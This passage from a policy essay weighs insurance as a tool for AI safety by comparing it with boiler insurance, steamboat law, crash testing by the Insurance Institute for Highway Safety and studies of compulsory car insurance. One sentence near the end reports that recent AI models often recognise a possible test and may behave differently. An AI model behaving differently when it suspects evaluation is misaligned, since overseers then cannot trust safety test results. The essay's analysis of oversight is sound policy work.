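New equipment may also have caused some of the drop. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the pumps feeding a boiler stopped along with the engine and the water could run dangerously low. A separate pump that kept working while the boat stood still came into wide use shortly before 1852. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than federal inspection. There were no similar rivers without the law to compare, so the data cannot fully separate these explanations. But Hartford could not have caused the fall, because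 it opened fourteen years after the Act.

The strict rules of the 1852 Act did not prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865. The boat had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, and over 1,700 died. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, attributes the disaster to overloading, corruption and the Act's enforcement by local officials without a central agency. In 1871 Congress created a central agency, extended licensing to ships' masters and allowed inspectors to limit passenger numbers.

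### State codes on land

On land, insurers were decades ahead of effective law. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) said that most states probably had some provision for inspecting boilers already, but that it amounted to almost nothing in practice. Massachusetts adopted its boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion and fire in Brockton killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code in 1914–15, which states then adopted.

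Insurers probably influenced what these codes contained. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* claims that the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. Munich Re owns Hartford, and its praise does not establish who wrote which legal rule. Still, by 1907 Hartford had forty years of inspection records, and anyone drafting a code had good reason to use them. Insurers could not impose the rules on owners who bought no insurance, but the states then did, as cities had done with the electrical code.

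Railway locomotives provide a small test of whether law can reduce boiler explosions without insurance. Fitch says that locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and had an especially bad record. He reported "a noticeable decrease" in explosions after federal regulators took control of their design and inspection. He had only a year or two of figures, but he was writing about the boiler insurance business and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of regulation.

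### Trout's case for a specialised insurer

Trout offers a theory of when insurance should reduce accidents. He argues that companies are too careless when they could never pay for all the harm they might cause, expect a government rescue, are overconfident, or are racing their competitors. The stronger these distortions are, the more an insurer could help. Whether it succeeds depends on the kind of risk, the customers, the insurer itself and the competition the insurer faces.

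He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Bystanders can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, as injured customers can, and people are especially bad at judging rare disasters. He thinks frontier AI developers fit this description.

Trout would legally require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. Ideally they would all belong to one specialised mutual, which could not lose customers to a more lenient rival as the Philadelphia Contributionship did over its policy on trees. He would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He also favours making the developer liable whether or not it was at fault. He does not expect the mutual to emerge without government action.

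The history of boiler insurance supports parts of this theory. Boiler explosions killed workers and bystanders, and many steamboat owners could not have paid for the harm. Hartford was a specialist with no American competitor for its first seventeen years, and boiler insurers spent heavily on inspection. In Britain, most owners never signed up, which illustrates why Trout wants a legal requirement. But the British case also suggests that insurers may oppose one, even though it would bring them customers.

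The boiler record is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 a proper average amount of cover per boiler, but the Brockton disaster destroyed about $250,000 of property. Fitch thought it impossible to predict when such a disaster would come or what it would cost, and recommended the best possible inspection instead. Inspectors learned their trade by regularly finding small defects, while an insurer that covers only AI catastrophes would have few comparable cases to learn from.

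Nuclear power is closer to what Trout has in mind, with a few large operators and a small chance of enormous harm. He acknowledges that the operators of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, were already insured. One accident does not refute him, because insurance could make meltdowns rarer without preventing every one. But all American commercial reactors are insured and federally regulated, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with. The nuclear record therefore cannot show that his proposed insurer would work, and Three Mile Island is a reason not to rely on that insurer alone.

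### Whether an inspector can find AI defects

Boiler inspection worked as well as it did because engineers eventually understood why boilers fail. Thin metal is weak in any boiler, and a boiler that survives one and a half times its working pressure has a known margin of safety. Some AI faults are as easy to check for as an overloaded safety valve. An inspector can check whether a company keeps logs, limits what an AI agent may do without approval, and has switched on the safeguards it advertises.

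Checking the model itself is much harder. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that nobody knows an efficient general method for verifying even simple properties of a large neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. It adds that OpenAI conceded when it released GPT-4 in 2023 that it could not test for every vulnerability. Inspectors can run thousands of trials and measure how often a model fails, which is useful for common errors. But no test of a model yet works like the water test, where passing at a higher pressure gives good reason to trust the boiler at a lower one.

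AI inspectors would also have to return more often. The corrosion that Marten describes took about a year and a half to develop in one of the quickest cases and eight years in others, so a yearly visit had a good chance of catching it. But a developer can replace a model overnight, and the last inspection report then covers a system that customers no longer use.

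## Car insurers and crash testing: what tests, death rates and statistical studies show

Car insurers have something close to the water test that AI inspectors lack. They can crash competing cars under the same conditions and later compare the results with deaths on the road. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, does this work. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded it in 1959, "nearly a decade before federal action". They say its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century.

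### The institute's first decade

Three insurance associations created the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to support other organisations' work on highway safety, according to its *Who we are*. It did not test cars in its early years. In 1968 its board voted to make it a research body, according to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*. Insurers then told it to collect data on crashes and repair costs, as IIHS recalled on its fiftieth anniversary, and hired William Haddon to lead the work. Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of the federal highway safety agency, took over in 1969, and the institute began testing bumpers that year.

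By then Congress had already passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, in September 1966. The first federal standards for new cars took effect in January 1968. Some states acted earlier. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, according to Kahane (2015), *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). About half the states had laws on belts or their anchorages by 1964, and American manufacturers fitted front lap belts as standard by 1964 or 1965.

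Some of the earliest improvements came from the car industry itself. In the 1950s, researchers found that doors often burst open in crashes, and people were thrown out. Manufacturers strengthened the latches, and the automotive engineers' professional society published a standard in 1962 and a tougher one in 1965. Doors opened in 43 percent of recorded crashes involving pre-1956 cars and 12 percent of those involving 1967–68 models. The federal rule on door locks largely copied the engineers' standard, much as cities adopted the electrical code.

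Insurers' crash ratings came too late to spread seat belts or front airbags before the law required them, although some credit ratings and premium discounts with doing so. The institute published its first crash ratings in 1995, whereas the federal government had begun publishing its own with the 1979 models. Buyers could order airbags on some large General Motors cars in 1974 and 1975, but only 10,281 did, and no manufacturer offered them on the next eight years' models. Insurers' discounts had therefore not created a market for airbags by the end of that period.

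The claim is more justified for later equipment such as side airbags. No federal standard explicitly requires side airbags, and Kahane thinks the institute's side crash test may have encouraged manufacturers to install them.

### A crash at 40 miles an hour

The institute's first rated test imitates a head-on collision in which the fronts of two similar cars only partly overlap. Engineers run a car at 40 miles an hour into a crushable aluminium barrier that covers 40 percent of the car's width on the driver's side. In the federal frontal test, the car hits a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour, which spreads the force across its whole front. In the institute's test, less of the car's structure absorbs the force, so the cabin is more likely to collapse.

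A dummy in the driver's seat carries sensors that record the forces on its head, neck, chest and legs. Engineers also measure how far the crash pushed the steering wheel, footwell and other parts into the cabin, and study film of the dummy's movements. They combine the results into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The cabin measurements are useful because the dummy has one size and one seating position, and a taller person might have hit something that it narrowly missed.

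At first about half of the cars were rated marginal or poor, but nearly all have been rated good since the 2013 model year. The institute then studied how people were still dying in cars rated good, and in 2012 it added a crash with only 25 percent overlap. Most cars did badly again, then improved on the driver's side. In 2017 the institute introduced the same test on the passenger's side to make sure manufacturers protected both sides. Published tests are useful because manufacturers can see exactly what to fix, but this is also a reason to keep changing the tests.

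### Whether good ratings mean fewer deaths

*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) summarises three earlier studies by institute researchers on whether the ratings predict what happens on the road: Farmer (2005), Teoh and Lund (2011), and Teoh and Monfort (2023). The table lists them with Kahane's evaluation of the federal test, which compared cars with better and worse chest readings.

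| Researchers | Test | Real crashes compared | Reduction in drivers' risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahane | Federal frontal | 125 head-on collisions between better and worse cars | 19% |
| Farmer | 40% overlap | Head-on collisions between good and poor cars | 74% |
| Farmer | 40% overlap | All collisions between good and poor cars | 34% |
| Teoh and Lund | Side | Side crashes, good against poor | 70% |
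| Teoh and Monfort | 25% overlap | Frontal crashes, good against poor | 12% |

Head-on collisions give the most convincing comparison because both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters who was driving more carefully. Farmer's estimate of 74 percent is imprecise, with a plausible range of 28 to 91 percent, and his estimate for all collisions is compatible with no effect. Crash tests therefore seem to predict deaths well in the kind of crash they imitate, but less reliably across driving as a whole.

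Most of this evidence comes from the institute's own staff, but federal results point the same way. Kahane reports a comparison of 10,983 side-impact deaths with 12,019 frontal ones, in which two-door cars with the best dummy readings in side-impact tests had 24 percent fewer side-impact deaths, relative to frontal deaths, than those with the worst. Four-door cars showed no reliable relationship between test scores and deaths, partly because their scores varied too little.

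It is harder to say how many lives the ratings programme saved. Schumacher and colleagues estimate 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. For each test and year, they start from the number of deaths, *F*, the reduction in risk in good cars, *E*, and the share of cars rated good, *G*. They then ask how many people would have died if that share had stayed at its starting level, *G*₀:

lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

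Suppose 1,000 people died in a year, good cars halved the risk of death, and their share had risen from 20 to 80 percent. The formula gives 500 lives saved. But if half of all cars would have been good without the ratings, because of new laws or ordinary competition, the programme saved only 250.

The institute's estimate assumes that nothing else would have raised the share. Its researchers defend this assumption by citing the timing. For example, about 90 percent of the cars they rated had already earned a good rating in the side test when the government added a side crash into a pole for 2012 models. This is a reasonable argument for giving the institute much, but not all, of the credit.

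The new estimate also has a selection problem like the one with insured boilers. It compares deaths per registered car and does not adjust for the driver's age or sex or the car's weight. The researchers found that people in lower-rated cars were less likely to wear belts, so they analysed belted and unbelted people separately, which lowered the total from 52,937. But drivers who don't wear belts may also drive faster, and the estimate would include some of that difference as an effect of the car.

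Kahane declined to credit the institute's tests with saving lives. Manufacturers were introducing airbags and meeting new standards in the same years, and he did not want to count the same lives twice. He did credit the early federal ratings, because little else about frontal protection changed in the early 1980s. Belted drivers of 1983–86 models were 20 percent less likely to die in head-on collisions with other cars than those in 1979–82 models. The evidence that best isolates the effect of publishing crash ratings therefore comes from a government programme.

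### The fall in deaths per mile

The advocates' 90 percent figure is accurate, but much of the fall came before insurers founded the institute in 1959. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated in 1999 that the death rate fell from 18 per 100 million miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. It was already a little over 5 by 1959, so it fell by about 70 percent before then and by about two-thirds over the next 38 years.

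By Kahane's figures, deaths per mile among people in cars, vans and light trucks fell 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Safer vehicles and wider use of belts alone would have cut the rate by 56 percent. Everything else, including better roads and medical care and fewer young drivers, would alone have cut it by 57 percent. Together they left 19 percent of the original rate, because the first change left 44 percent and the second left 43 percent of that.

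Kahane estimates the lives saved by working backwards from actual deaths. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers who would die in frontal collisions in cars of 1960 design, 879 would still die if the cars had steering columns that collapse on impact, 510 if the drivers also wore three-point belts, and 381 if the cars also had airbags. He therefore infers that for every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in modern cars, the equipment saved another 619. Applying this method to every type of crash, he estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by belts.

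That total includes the effect of equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily or before a standard applied, such as the stronger door latches, so it does not measure what federal law achieved. The same caution applies to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

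State laws on wearing seat belts provide clearer evidence. Kahane estimates that safety equipment saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. The cars on the road changed only gradually over those four years, but states began requiring people to wear the belts that millions of them already had in their cars.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to car safety rules in 1975. He argued that people in safer cars would drive more aggressively, which is the same reasoning as moral hazard. He used data from before the federal standards to predict later death rates, and the actual rates were no lower than predicted. He concluded that any gain for people in cars came with more pedestrian deaths and more accidents.

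Kahane's method cannot rule this out, because it assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. But Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when many older cars were still in use and Kahane estimates the reduction in deaths at only 5 percent, which would be easy to miss. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later compared states before and after they passed belt laws and found that deaths fell, with no significant sign that belted drivers took more risks. Some drivers may still respond as Peltzman expected, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit.

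The institute's researchers are more cautious than the advocates. They found that the risk of driver death in 2009 models was about half that in 1984 models. *The effects of vehicle redesign on the risk of driver death* credits vehicle changes, whether they came from regulation and consumer testing or from buyers' changing demands. More recently, progress has stalled. Autobody News' *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Drop Below 40,000 for First Time Since 2020* gives a rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, above the 2013–19 average of 1.13.

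### The airbag fight

Insurers helped spread airbags mainly by political means. The federal agency first proposed requiring automatic protection (airbags or belts that fasten themselves) in 1970, then repeatedly delayed it. The institute crash-tested cars with airbags and showed film of the tests to a congressional committee. When the agency cancelled the requirement in 1981, State Farm and other insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision, and in 1984 the agency issued a new rule, to take effect from 1986.

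Under that rule, the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws. This gave car manufacturers a reason to lobby for such laws, which did more for safety in the 1980s than airbags did. Over 90 percent of the 1987 and 1988 cars that met the new rule did so with automatic belts. But buyers preferred airbags, and all new cars had two by the 1997 model year, a year before the law required it.

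Insurers deserve credit for their persistence, but they won by getting a regulator to act on airbags. The benefits were smaller than the government had predicted. In 1977 the agency expected airbags to cut deaths by 40 percent, largely because tests with dummies had suggested that people could survive hitting a wall at 35 miles an hour. It assumed that they would survive almost any frontal crash at that speed or below. But real crashes included fires, rollovers and collapsed cabins, and later studies put the reduction in driver deaths at about 12 percent.

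Airbags also killed some of the people they were meant to protect. By January 2009 the agency had confirmed the deaths of 191 infants and children from airbags that inflated in fairly slow crashes. Regulators and manufacturers responded with gentler airbags, switches to turn them off, and sensors that detect a small passenger. Finding this problem required detailed records of real crashes, because the standard test used adult dummies and would not have revealed it.

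### Compulsory insurance and careless driving

Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, treats the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as a model for AI because insurers must pay for the harm cars cause and so want accurate information about safety. Yet car insurers do not make a good crash rating a condition of cover. The ratings work mostly by influencing buyers, who want to survive a crash themselves. The institute's first ratings covered crashes that hurt a car's own occupants, and it did not rate systems that brake for pedestrians until 2019. Publishing a safety rating may have much less effect on sales of an AI system that mainly endangers people other than its buyers.

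The strongest evidence on compulsory car insurance comes from a 2004 study by the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths. They studied all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998, while many states were making insurance compulsory. Dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance, so a simple comparison of insurance and deaths would be misleading. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used the new laws to isolate changes in how many drivers had cover. They also found that no-fault laws, which limited drivers' liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6 percent.

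The method assumes that the insurance laws affected deaths only through insurance. That is hard to prove, because a state that changes its insurance law may also change its policing or its roads. The study also concerns ordinary drivers, whose insurers had few ways to see how they drove. An insurer could watch a handful of AI developers much more closely. Still, the result is a direct warning about moral hazard for anyone who wants a law making AI insurance compulsory. Weil accepts that policyholders should keep paying part of their losses, and any such law should require it.

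### Loss data for AI

Car insurers can learn from a very large number of accidents. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims from companies with over 85 percent of the private car insurance market and publishes losses by make and model. Its data showed that cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, had 15 to 17 percent lower collision losses. Manufacturers then installed the system more widely, before the government required it. The data also showed that small cars had more collision losses than larger ones, although many people had expected fewer because small cars were easier to manoeuvre.

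AI insurers have nothing comparable, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to behave like cyber insurers. They find that cyber insurers base prices on crude indicators such as firm size because they lack good evidence on which security measures prevent losses. A company whose premium depends mainly on its size saves little by improving its security. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives a more favourable account, in which underwriters extensively assess a client's security before offering cover. The two accounts could both be right, because an insurer can ask many questions and turn away the worst applicants without knowing how much each safeguard reduces losses.

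Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete loss records. They covered satellite launches before they had any data on satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. For AI, he would base the price on what an insurer can observe in advance, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer releases the model. This answers the objection that nobody could sell the insurance, but it is less convincing as an account of how insurers would make AI safer, since they can charge a high price for an unfamiliar risk without knowing how to reduce it. Schwarcz and Wolff consider cyber insurance, another of Weil's examples, a failure at reducing risk.

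Safety tests can fill part of the gap, but insurers also need to know whether the results predict real harm. Crash researchers could check their ratings against thousands of deaths, and airbag forecasts were badly wrong until researchers checked them against such data. Unlike cars, recent AI models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which may change how they behave.

CSIS says its other proposals depend on filling the gap in data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are. AI insurers could follow the car insurers' example by pooling their claims and recording which model and version was involved, what it was doing and which safeguards were on. A single insurer might see too few failures of a particular model to tell whether the product was bad or the failures were due to chance.
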